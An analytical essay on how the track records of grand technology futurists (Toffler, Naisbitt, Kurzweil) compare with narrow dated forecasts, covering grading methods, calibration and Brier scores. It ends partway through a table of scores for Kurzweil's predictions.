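# Grand Technology Futurists and Narrow Quantitative Forecasts: How Their Track Records Compare

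## Two kinds of technology forecast and how they are graded

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies will appear, when, how well they will work and what will follow from them. Companies do it to decide what to develop, and armies do it because a major weapons programme can take twenty years from concept to first use. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a count of at least 23 organisations that sell technology forecasts as their main product. Futurists also write for a general audience about where technology is taking society as a whole. People who expect artificial intelligence to transform the world sometimes argue from the broad course of history and sometimes from measured trends. One way to judge how far to trust either argument is to look at how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.

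A *stage theory* is a forecast whose author divides history into a few eras or sweeping shifts and names the one that comes next. Alvin Toffler, for example, famously described a third wave arriving after an agricultural wave and an industrial wave. A *narrow forecast* is a claim about one measurable quantity or event, with a date by which anyone can check it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as written.

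The same person can make both kinds of forecast. Ray Kurzweil, for example, has divided the history of the universe into epochs and has also published long lists of what computers would be doing in 2009 and 2019. Comparing the two kinds of reasoning therefore requires sorting statements before sorting authors. Graders can score only the narrow claims, so the percentage a stage theorist got right covers the checkable remarks scattered through the books. It is at best indirect evidence on whether the theorist chose the right eras. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded a list of well-known futurists in 2022, gave neither Toffler nor John Naisbitt a percentage, because most of what they predicted was too vague to score.

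### From a book to a percentage

*Retrospective grading* means checking old forecasts after their date and judging which came true. It usually produces a *hit rate*, the share of the graded forecasts that the judges call correct. Graders make several decisions in turning a book's forecasts into a percentage, and each decision can change the result.

A grader first has to choose texts, and starting from people who are famous for having been right would decide the result in advance. Luu took Wikipedia's list of futurists and found a poor record for every one of them, then added several better forecasters from memory and warned that this second group was a biased choice. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), wanted authors who had thought about technology but were famous for something else, and chose three science fiction writers, counting only their nonfiction.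 Kott and Perconti searched for works from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and excluded those with no clear date or too little technical detail. They thought a 1992 assessment by Andrew Krepinevich was insightful but excluded it because it named no year. Five sources remained, including an adventure novel. Some filter like this is unavoidable, but it removes the writing that is closest to a stage theory.

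Graders also differ in how they treat hedged forecasts. Kott and Perconti removed the hedges. If an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if certain research went well, they graded the claim that it would be available by 2020. This makes grading possible but presents cautious authors as confident. Luu does not count anything an author said "may well" happen, since no outcome could make it false. Graders also disagree about how many forecasts a text contains. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract the technology predictions from a single newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. The model found between 6 and 17, depending on the run, whereas human readers had found 14.

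Part of that spread comes from how graders split or combine predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers grade this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, for a score of one out of two. As a single prediction about roads, it looks more like a miss. A commenter on the exercise pointed out that one could likewise state the continuation of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) once, or as separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and algorithms, which would nearly all come true or fail together. Kott and Perconti merged overlapping statements, which reduced their list from 95 to 81, but they kept contradictory ones. One author on their list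 predicts an electromagnetic gun firing from an aircraft by 2020, and another predicts that no such guns will be available on ground or air platforms, so the pooled list could never have scored 100%.

Differences in what counts as true probably do the most to make studies hard to compare. Muehlhauser, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), commissioned an engineer to grade several hundred old forecasts. The resulting study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's *horizon* on either side of the predicted date. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. The event can therefore come up to three years early or late for a ten-year forecast, and more than eight for a 28-year forecast. Carbon dioxide reached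 380 parts per million around 2005, so the failed forecast from 1972 counts as a success under this rule.

The same rule marks some forecasts wrong that look better. In notes that Open Philanthropy published with the essay, Muehlhauser describes a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. Mullins marked it wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985, too early for the window, though most people would call the forecast close to the true 1990 figure of 58.5%. A 1975 forecast of which antennas the deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985 failed by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972.

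Kott and Perconti were more lenient about early arrivals. They counted a technology as correct if a fully tested system, a product on sale or an experimental deployment existed anywhere in the world by the end of 2020. They compared their average of 76% with the 14% that Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found for horizons of eleven years or more in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Fye and colleagues had used the 30% window, so the two numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from forecasting skill and how much from the grading rule. Strictness can also change the score for a single set of predictions. Luu gives the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his 2004 predictions if they are read as written, and 7 or 8 if getting the direction right is enough.

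Judges also differ. Armstrong's nine volunteers assessed Kurzweil's 172 statements about 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". A separate group of volunteers assessing the same statements arrived at 30%. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 statements in an overlapping set as correct, or 86%. Kott and Perconti used ten senior Army scientists, with at least four judging each statement. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, favouring whoever knew the field best. That seems to me a sensible way to get the facts right, but it adds another layer of judgement between the votes and the result.

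Even after forecasts are graded, the overall score depends on how the results are summarized. For the same 81 statements, Kott and Perconti report an average mark of 0.76 with partial credit, a share of 0.81 that were at least half right, and a share of 0.89 that pointed to a line of research still active and promising. Luu found a wider gap in Armstrong's later exercise on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Pooling all the votes gives 12% "true", while averaging the votes on each prediction first leaves 3 of 105 predictions that round to "true". Luu is right that the pooled figure is not a share of predictions, since volunteers could choose which predictions to grade. But averaging is harsh, because a few dissenters can pull a prediction out of the "true" category.

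No version of the hit rate counts technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the subjectivity of the judges. If a forecaster in 1985 had predicted only ten modest improvements to the fax machine, and all ten had happened, the forecaster would have a perfect score despite failing to foresee the web.

### Difficulty, baselines and confidence

The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Luu attributes this to Caplan mostly waiting for someone to take an extreme position and then betting against it. That takes good judgement, but it will never produce an early forecast of a big change. A hit rate means little without considering *difficulty*, which is how surprising a forecast would have seemed to informed people when its author made it. Kurzweil's hits in Luu's sample were mostly unsurprising, such as the wide use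 of cochlear implants by 2019, so it would be odd to excuse his misses as the result of bold forecasting.

The graders for Karnofsky's project scored the difficulty of each forecast from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). These scores are better than nothing, but the graders assigned them decades later, when past events tend to seem more predictable than they were.

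A *baseline* helps measure how hard a forecast was with less guesswork. It is a simple rival method, such as predicting "no change" or "the trend continues", applied to the same questions. Muehlhauser suggests a straight-line extrapolation, or a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the baseline can be random guessing, which is right half the time on two-way questions and a third of the time on three-way questions. Philip Tetlock measured experts against it in his forecasting tournaments. Forecasts in old books can rarely be compared with any of these baselines. When Armstrong wrote that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance for Kurzweil, a commenter asked how to calculate chance, and the reply was that there was no decent way to do it.

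The other missing piece is stated confidence. *Calibration* is the match between the confidence a forecaster states and how often the claims come true: of the claims given 90%, about nine in ten should happen. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

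Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of 100 claims and 45 come true. Each hit costs $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each miss costs $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total is $45 \times 0.01 + 55 \times 0.81 = 45$, and dividing by 100 gives 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Other ways of putting probabilities on the same 100 claims give quite different scores:

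| Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% on every claim | 0.45 |
| 5% on every claim | 0.41 |
| 50% on every claim | 0.25 |
| 45% on every claim | 0.25 |
| 90% on 40 claims, of which 36 come true; 15% on the other 60, of which 9 come true | 0.11 |

The forecaster who says 45% for every claim is perfectly calibrated but scores barely better than the coin-flipper, because a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing the claims that will come true from those that will not. The forecaster in the last row generally gives higher probabilities to the claims that come true.

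The 5% row illustrates Karnofsky's point that overconfidence and having nothing useful to say are different failings. If informed people at the time would have given each claim a 5% chance, they would have scored 0.41, nearly as badly as the forecaster who said 90%. The forecaster would have been far too sure but would still have noticed something they missed. If the claims were commonplace, the same 45% hit rate would be an embarrassment.

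### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts tend to be at horizons of ten years or more, because Open Philanthropy makes grants based on such forecasts. The few systematic evaluations Muehlhauser found, including the study by Mullins, shared most of the same faults. Muehlhauser concluded, for seven reasons, that past forecasting exercises teach little of value.

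1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars at 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and official statistics can settle that. A 1964 forecast promised a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, that is one decade; if it means billions, it is another. A forecaster can get round this by naming a judge in advance and predicting the judge's verdict, but the method is often too expensive, and the forecast is then partly about the judge.
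2. Some precise forecasts are impossible to check in practice. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, which disagreed, and one of them started counting at 15. Of 761 forecasts that looked specific enough to assess, the team managed to verify 435.
3. Forecasters rarely state probabilities. They write "possibly" or "likely", and readers take such words to mean hugely different things.
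4. There is usually no baseline. Mullins did compare the forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing, partly because it treats every forecast as a guess at a date. "Fusion power will not be a significant source of energy in 2000" is not a guess at a date.
5. The incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most prominent exercises never did.
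6. The studies cannot show why some forecasts did better. Almost all of Mullins's forecasts from expert panels came from one 1964 document, for instance, so a low score for expert panels might be a low score for that document.
7. Past forecasters may differ too much from present ones. Tetlock's tournaments avoid most of the other problems, but few of the results available in 2019 reached ten years ahead. The questions were also far more carefully worded than the ones Open Philanthropy's staff write for themselves, while the staff have had calibration training that earlier forecasters mostly lacked.

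These seven reasons justify distrust of confident claims that long-range forecasting works or fails, including claims based on a handful of famous hits or blunders. They are not evidence that it fails. They weaken comparisons between studies most, because the rules, judges and questions all differ. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Kott and Perconti's judges, using one rule, gave forecasts about information technologies an average of 0.87 and forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65, though the information forecasts may have been easier. The first reason is usually enough to prevent stage theories from being graded at all.

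## Toffler's waves and Naisbitt's megatrends

Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt each wrote a best-selling stage theory, and their books contain enough numbers and dates to be partly checked. Toffler (1928–2016) was an American journalist who worked closely with his wife, Heidi Toffler. Naisbitt ran a consulting firm that studied social trends for large American companies.

### Acceleration and the three waves

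In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler argued that the speed of social change matters apart from its direction, and that this speed was increasing. He attributed the acceleration to a loop in which people put an idea to practical use, the product spreads, and its spread gives people further ideas. He cited evidence that these steps were taking less time. One study of twenty major innovations found that the time from discovery to useful technology had fallen by more than 60% since the start of the century. Another found that household appliances introduced in the United States before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took eight.

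The appliance figures exaggerate the change. A researcher in the 1960s could not have recorded a 34-year lag for a product that went on sale in 1950, so some of the drop occurs because the later products had not been on sale long enough to show a long lag. Toffler also pointed out that new machines combine with old ones, and that the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of machines. Ten machines allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty allow over a million. But nearly all of the million are useless, and their number doesn't predict how many good inventions to expect.

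The second half of Toffler's argument was that people can adapt only so fast. Beyond that limit they would suffer "future shock", a state of stress and disorientation that Toffler called a real sickness and said was already affecting growing numbers of people. Unless people learned to control the rate of change, society was heading for a "massive adaptational breakdown".

The stages are mostly in the background of *Future Shock*, where agriculture and industry give way to super-industrialism. Toffler (1980) made them the main subject of *The Third Wave*. The first wave, agriculture, began ten thousand years ago and took thousands of years to play out. The second, industrial civilisation, took three hundred years. Toffler wrote that the third would probably finish in a few decades. It would bring renewable energy, production methods that made most assembly lines obsolete, households other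 than the nuclear family, and the "electronic cottage", a home equipped for paid work. It would also topple bureaucracies and shrink the role of the nation-state.

That timetable is based on the lengths of two earlier waves, which depend on how Toffler divided history. He conceded that history could be split into 12, 38 or 157 pieces, but preferred three because more would hide the major divisions. That is a fair choice for a readable history but a poor basis for estimating how long the next wave will last.

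### Toffler's numbers against later data

Toffler makes his plainest numerical claims early in *Future Shock*. He reported that the world's urban population was growing by 6.5% a year, enough to double it in eleven years. (Luu's notes describe this as a doubling of total population, but Toffler was writing about cities.) The United Nations estimates that about 1.35 billion people lived in cities in 1970 and that this number did not double until the late 1990s. Urban growth in the 1960s had been closer to 3% a year than 6.5%, so Toffler had the current rate wrong, regardless of whether the trend would last.

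The economic claim started from better data. Output in the rich OECD countries had grown by 4.5% to 5% a year between 1960 and 1968, a rate that doubles output about every fifteen years. Toffler added that the doubling times were shrinking, and that a person might live through five doublings and see society produce 32 times as much. Growth slowed instead, and American output in 2020 was a little under four times its 1970 level. Doubling every fifteen years would have made it ten times as large.

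Toffler listed travel speeds of 8 miles per hour for a camel caravan, 100 for a steam locomotive in the 1880s, 400 for aircraft in 1938 and about 800 twenty years later, and 18,000 for space capsules in the 1960s. He used the series as evidence that change was accelerating and would continue to accelerate, but he gave no future speed. The Apollo 10 crew reached about 24,800 miles per hour in May 1969, a record that stood for more than half a century. Airliners fly no faster now than they did in 1970, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired in 2003.

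In Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), the futurist Andrew Curry objects that Toffler's list, which runs from trains to space capsules, does not compare like with like. More generally, he argues that growth often follows an S-curve, speeding up and then levelling off, and that Toffler mistook the steepest stretch for a new normal. He adds that 1970 was almost the last year in which anyone could have made such claims about growth in the rich countries.

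Toffler predicted that bureaucracy would give way to "ad-hocracy", his word for organisations built from temporary teams. Luu gives the prediction a date of 1995 to 2020, but that date comes from the social psychologist Warren Bennis, who had forecast the end of bureaucracy within 25 to 50 years. Toffler quoted Bennis's forecast with approval but also wrote that it would be a long time before the last hierarchy disappeared. Project teams did become common, but large companies and government departments still have grades, managers and reporting lines. Luu also notes that technology has let some employers watch their staff more closely than they could in 1970.

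The same chapter contains a more specific forecast from the businessman George Kozmetsky. He predicted that by 2001, 65% of the American workforce would work for organisations that deal mainly with one-of-a-kind problems, in which he included government and many advanced technology companies. Government employed about one worker in six that year. The technology companies would have needed to employ nearly half the workforce to make up the difference, but they employed far less than that.

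Toffler's forecast about home working fared better. *Future Shock* mentions the idea briefly in a discussion of communes, saying that communal living would become practical for more people once they could do much of society's work at home through computer links. By 1980 Toffler had given the idea its own chapter. According to US census figures, the share of workers based mainly at home was 2.3% in 1980, 5.7% in 2019, almost 18% in 2021 and about 14% in 2023. He was right about the direction, but most of the rise came forty years later, because of a pandemic.

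Toffler also expected smaller families, with many couples having children late or not at all. The US fertility rate fell from about 2.5 children per woman in 1970 to about 1.6 in 2023, and the average age at first birth rose from about 21 to over 27. Childlessness among women in their early forties doubled from about 10% in 1976 to 20% in 2006, then fell somewhat. These predictions held up fairly well, although American birth rates had been falling since the late 1950s. His more detailed predictions were much wilder. He expected many couples to wait until retirement and then buy embryos, and he thought licensed "professional parents" might raise other people's children under contract.

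Toffler was seldom clear enough to judge, but where he was, Luu thought he tended to call a trend important just as it was about to stop. That description fits Toffler's forecasts of economic growth and travel speed well, but his family forecasts badly. Luu stopped reading before the chapter on families, at around the ninth of the book's twenty chapters, because the reasoning had become repetitive.

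### The successes that admirers cite

Other assessments of Toffler are kinder. Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future*, a lenient grading of nine futurists, doesn't score him because it considers *Future Shock* sociology. It credits him with an uncanny eye for emerging social trends, including temporary employment, divorce, subcultures and information overload. The *New York Times* obituary, quoted in the Dayton Daily News' *Toffler’s vision*, credits him with predicting cloning, personal computers, the internet, cable television and telecommuting. The Associated Press obituary, published in the South China Morning Post as *Future Shock author Alvin Toffler, who foresaw digital age’s disruptions*, adds email but counts underwater cities and endlessly rising prosperity as errors.

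Some of these successes look smaller in the original wording. Toffler did describe cloning from the nucleus of an adult cell, the method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. His date for human cloning came from the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who told him that someone would try it within fifteen years. Nobody is known to have cloned a person by 1985 or since. The Tofflers themselves claimed virtual reality as a success, and *Future Shock* does describe something like it, simulated experiences that people might be unable to tell from real ones. But Toffler's forecast was that selling experiences would eventually overtake services as the leading part of the economy, which can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

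Some of the blunders are also less serious as Toffler worded them. Graders often mention control of the weather, but Toffler wrote that finely calibrated control might be a long way off. The specific failure was a NASA official's testimony that the United States would soon be able to launch huge satellites to reflect sunlight onto the night side of the Earth. In the much-mocked pages on colonising the oceans, Toffler correctly expected "aqua-culture" to take its place beside agriculture. In 2022, for the first time, farms produced more fish and other aquatic animals than were caught in the wild, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

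Bennis, Kozmetsky, Lederberg and the NASA official were specialists whose forecasts Toffler collected, so much of his apparent record on dates is the record of 1960s experts forecasting in their own fields.

It is harder to settle whether future shock itself arrived. In GBH's *Future Shock Author Alvin Toffler Dies at 87* (2016), Stuart Candy, an academic futurist, says the Tofflers were wrong to expect a widespread social illness, though right to make people take acceleration seriously. Toffler's own explanation was that younger generations may have adapted. Colvin (2017), in *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, called future shock arguably the predominant force in the world. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, maintains that the exact opposite happened. Candy, Colvin and Gioia can disagree this completely because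 Toffler never said how to measure the condition. Rising crime, a supposed symptom mentioned in the *New York Times* obituary, can be measured. The American violent crime rate roughly halved between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, while personal computers, the internet and smartphones were spreading.

*The Third Wave* has the better reputation. Curry's Resilience essay says the book makes a testable proposition, mainly about the rise of the service economy, and that it has survived forty years of scrutiny. Richard Koch, in *The Third Wave Revisited*, credits Toffler with six accurate trends, including the shift to electronics and the movement of old industries to developing countries. Koch also says Toffler was not the first to notice the move to a post-industrial society.

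Toffler may deserve little credit for predicting the service economy in 1980, because his earlier book *Future Shock* had already reported that white-collar workers had outnumbered blue-collar workers outside American farming since about 1956. His predictions about changes still to come have had mixed results. Renewable electricity has grown quickly, but fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in the early 2020s. Toffler also expected people to produce more for their own use and depend less on buying and selling. In *4 Things Toffler Got Wrong*, Koch lists this predicted decline of the market economy first among the errors.

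### Naisbitt's newspapers

Unlike Toffler's books, Naisbitt's *Megatrends* (1982) had a stated procedure. Naisbitt's staff read more than two million articles about local events from twelve years of American local newspapers and tracked how much attention each subject received. Naisbitt traced this "content analysis" to the Second World War, when Allied analysts studied German newspapers for signs of economic strain. He gave the most weight to local papers because he believed that real trends start in places like Tampa, Hartford and Denver, and that only fads start at the top.

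The method assumes, in a passage Luu quotes, that the space a newspaper gives to news, the "news hole", stays about the same size for economic reasons, so editors who add a new subject must cut an old one. If that holds, a subject's share of the space measures how much society cares about it compared with everything else. Luu's sarcasm about this is fair, because newspapers add and drop pages as advertising rises and falls, and editors can change what they print without any matching change in society.

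Even if the news hole were perfectly fixed, two problems would remain. Newspapers print what is new, so a subject such as office computers can lose space because it has become ordinary. The counts also describe only the years in which the articles appeared. To forecast from them, Naisbitt had to assume that subjects gaining space would keep gaining it, which is ordinary extrapolation from an indirect measure.

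Each of the book's ten chapters describes one shift. The figures in the table below come from official US statistics, except those for trade, which come from the World Bank.

| Shift | What one can check | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial to information society | Manufacturing's share of jobs | Right: from about a fifth in 1982 to about 8% |
| Forced technology to "high tech/high touch" (people offset new machines with human contact) | Whether people would work and shop from home by computer | Wrong: Naisbitt doubted both |
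| National to world economy | Trade relative to world output | Right: from under 40% in 1980 to about 60% in 2008, then level |
| Short-term to long-term thinking | Whether companies would look past quarterly results | Rule Forty-Two counts it as a miss |
| Centralisation to decentralisation | Audiences of the big television networks; federal spending | Mixed: the networks declined, but federal spending took about the same share of GDP in 2023 as in 1982 |
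| Institutional help to self-help | Home schooling; health spending | Mixed: home schooling grew, but health spending rose from about 10% of GDP to over 17% |
| Representative to participatory democracy | Use of ballot initiatives | Mixed: more common in the states for a time, still no national vote |
| Hierarchies to networks | Whether computers would break up corporate hierarchies | Rule Forty-Two counts it as a miss |
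| North to South | Share of Americans living in the South and West | Right: from 52% in 1980 to 62% in 2020 |
| Either/or to multiple options | Television channels; kinds of household | Right, but very loose |

The results depend heavily on the test chosen. The shift to self-help would count as a success if judged by home schooling alone, but as a failure if judged only by medicine. The shifts that did best on firm numbers, in manufacturing, trade and migration to the South and West, were all well under way when Naisbitt wrote. The misses on long-term thinking and corporate hierarchies look more like hopes. Rule Forty-Two calls expecting the future to turn out the way one would like the "advocacy fallacy".

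Rule Forty-Two gives *Megatrends* 60%, with the home computer boom and the decline of Japan among its best predictions, but does not rate this very highly because Toffler had covered much of the same material a decade earlier. Luu found one concrete prediction in the graded part of the book and marked it wrong. Naisbitt predicted that by 2000 a home computer system, with its printer, monitor and modem, would cost about as much as a household's telephone, radio, recorder and television did in 1982. Luu puts that 1982 cost at roughly $535 in 2000 money. Basic computers without a monitor were selling for about that much by 2000, so the prediction was a near miss. Scored like the other futurists, Naisbitt would have 0%, with what Luu calls very wide error bars.

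Luu doesn't take the 0% seriously, but thinks Naisbitt's individual statements are like horoscopes. One amounts to saying that people in the future will think more about the future. Still, Luu thinks Naisbitt had a better general sense of where society was going than nearly every other futurist on the list, and that the chapter on the information society holds up well.

### Orientation as a defence

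Toffler anticipated this kind of grading. In the introduction to *Future Shock*, he wrote that no serious futurist deals in predictions, and he asked readers to put "probably" in front of every "will" and not to take the dates too strictly. He also wrote that theories don't have to be right to be useful, giving the example of medieval maps, which were full of mistakes but without which explorers could not have discovered the New World.

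This argument has some merit. Naisbitt's readers in 1982 could learn that work was leaving the factories and Americans were moving south, which was useful if they hadn't already noticed. Candy praises *Future Shock* for similar reasons, and Curry thinks its rough account helped Toffler write a better one ten years later.

But maps got better because sailors came back and reported where the coast really was. Toffler left little room for such correction. In the same introduction, he admits that some facts in the book are already out of date, but he treats this as confirmation of his thesis because it shows how fast the world is changing, so readers can't use these mistakes to correct the theory.

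Toffler and Naisbitt also claimed more for themselves than the defence allows, so it is fair to count their misses. Toffler wrote that *The Third Wave* was "not an objective forecast", but a few pages later he called the dawn of the new civilisation "the single most explosive fact of our lifetimes". On their website, the Tofflers took credit for predicting the break-up of the Soviet Union and the reunification of Germany. Luu looked for the source of the Soviet claim in *Future Shock* and could suggest only a passage about governments cracking under rapid change, which cites unrest in Berlin, New York, Turin, Tokyo, Washington and Chicago. Naisbitt was more consistent and presented his ten shifts as already under way, but his book was sold as a guide to the future, and in it he explained at some length why his method deserved confidence.

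Writing about the future can orient readers without giving dates and still be open to judgement. Luu's counterexample is a set of internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s by Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other executives. The memos had no timelines, so Luu could not score them either, but Luu rates their picture of the future far above anything by the listed futurists. Luu chose the memos from memory, knowing they had turned out well. The executives explained how the developments they foresaw were connected. They expected the web browser to become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system, and described how Microsoft could lose control of the internet as a result. A programmer could have acted on that prediction and noticed if it was turning out wrong.

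*Future Shock* gave readers much less to act on. Someone planning by it in 1970 would have been right to take temporary teams, late parenthood and working from home seriously. But they might well have invested in undersea hotels, and they would have expected the economy to be at least ten times as large by 2020.

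## Kurzweil's epochs and his dated predictions

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor born in 1948, made far more checkable predictions than Toffler or Naisbitt. He built a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and later developed commercial speech recognition. Around 1980 he started collecting figures on the speed and price of technology because he thought most inventions fail through bad timing. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he recalled wanting his products to suit the world that would exist when he finished them. He used the figures to develop a stage theory of the whole history of the universe and to make several hundred dated predictions.

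### Six epochs and one law

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides history into six epochs by what holds and processes information. The first four are based on atoms and molecules, DNA, brains, and human technology. In the fifth, people merge with their machines, and in the sixth, which he calls "The Universe Wakes Up", the resulting intelligence spreads beyond Earth. Each epoch uses the methods of the previous one to create the next. The Singularity, which begins with the fifth epoch, is his term for a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life is irreversibly transformed.

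Kurzweil kept all six epochs in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024), a review on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes his account of the merger of humans and machines, in which nanotechnology connects people's brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

Kurzweil knew about the first four epochs when he drew up the scheme, so their fit with the past is no evidence for the last two. His dates come from what he calls the *law of accelerating returns*, not from the epochs. He described this law to the website Big Think as the force behind the Singularity.

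*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) argues that technology improves at an increasing rate because inventors use the best existing tools to make better ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in developing it, which speeds it up further. Any one method eventually levels off as it reaches its limits, but the pressure to replace it produces a new one and growth continues. Kurzweil therefore expects a chain of S-curves, which is an answer to Curry's objection to Toffler. By 2001 computing had been through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it was doubling more and more quickly, from every three years before 1950 to every two years by the mid-1960s and every year by 2001.

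He then applied the idea to progress in general. He wrote that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. But progress in general has no unit of measurement, whereas computing can be measured in calculations per dollar. Kurzweil has to decide which past events were major shifts and measure the gaps between them, a weakness his method shares with Toffler's waves. He also told a Nobel laureate that a hundred years of progress would take only 25, but a rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives only about 67 years' worth in that time. To get 100, each decade has to run from the start at the rate it should reach only at the end.

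There is also a mathematical version, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book. Let *V* be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = W_0\, e^{c_1 c_2 t}$$

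That is ordinary exponential growth. If the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, as $$N = c_3 e^{c_4 t},$$ and knowledge grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate keeps rising:

$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$$

Kurzweil's equations depend almost entirely on the assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing knowledge. The rate could instead be proportional to some power *a* of existing knowledge. If *a* is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil considers that case and sets it aside because a finite amount of matter can hardly hold infinite knowledge. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, *a* could be one half, and knowledge would grow only with the square of time rather than exponentially. He calls his assumption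 conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects, but he doesn't measure *a*, so the equations add little to the plotted data.

### From a price curve to daily life

The same appendix fits a curve to the twentieth-century machines. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys, then

$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,\times\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

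Kurzweil estimates that imitating a human brain takes 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He projects that a thousand dollars will buy that much computing power around 2023, and that one cent will buy it around 2037. Around 2049, he projects, a thousand dollars will buy as much computing power as ten billion brains.

Even a large error in the brain estimate would not change these dates much. Kurzweil calculates that simulating every connection between neurons in detail would take about 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second. That is a thousand times the brain estimate, but the curve reaches it only eight years later. An error in the growth rate would change the dates far more.

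AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the book's argument from hardware to software, which machines also need in order to think. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and so were the databases of scans and models. Kurzweil inferred that researchers would learn to copy the brain's methods, and that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

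He then makes predictions about society, and each one needs an assumption that the curve can't support. Cheap, small chips make it possible to put computers into jewellery, but people also have to want them there. He predicted that in the schools of 2009, software would do the teaching while teachers looked after motivation and well-being. That required the software to be good, and parents, teachers and governments to accept it.

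Kurzweil's hardware prediction for 2023 was too optimistic. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2022 sold for about 1,600 dollars and performed about 80 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. That is about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per thousand dollars, some 200 times less than his curve gives for 2023. The shortfall is about 25 times if one counts the less precise 8-bit operations that many AI programs use. Computing did keep getting exponentially cheaper, which many people had doubted, but the doubling time stopped shrinking. expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an unofficial summary of the 2024 book, puts the doubling time at about 16 months. At that pace, hardware would reach the curve's 2023 level six to ten years late.

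Luu thinks Kurzweil could have foreseen this. Around 2000, chip engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and lecturers were telling undergraduates so. Luu also accuses Kurzweil of getting an accelerating curve for chips by joining the figures for silicon to one much older point. Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism behind it. Researchers have since tested cost trends of this kind statistically across many technologies.

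### Six scores for one forecaster

Most assessments of Kurzweil's predictions start from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The volunteers' figures in this table are shares of all their verdicts, with "weakly true" counted as right and "weakly false" as wrong.

| Judges | What they judged | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
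| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 65% |
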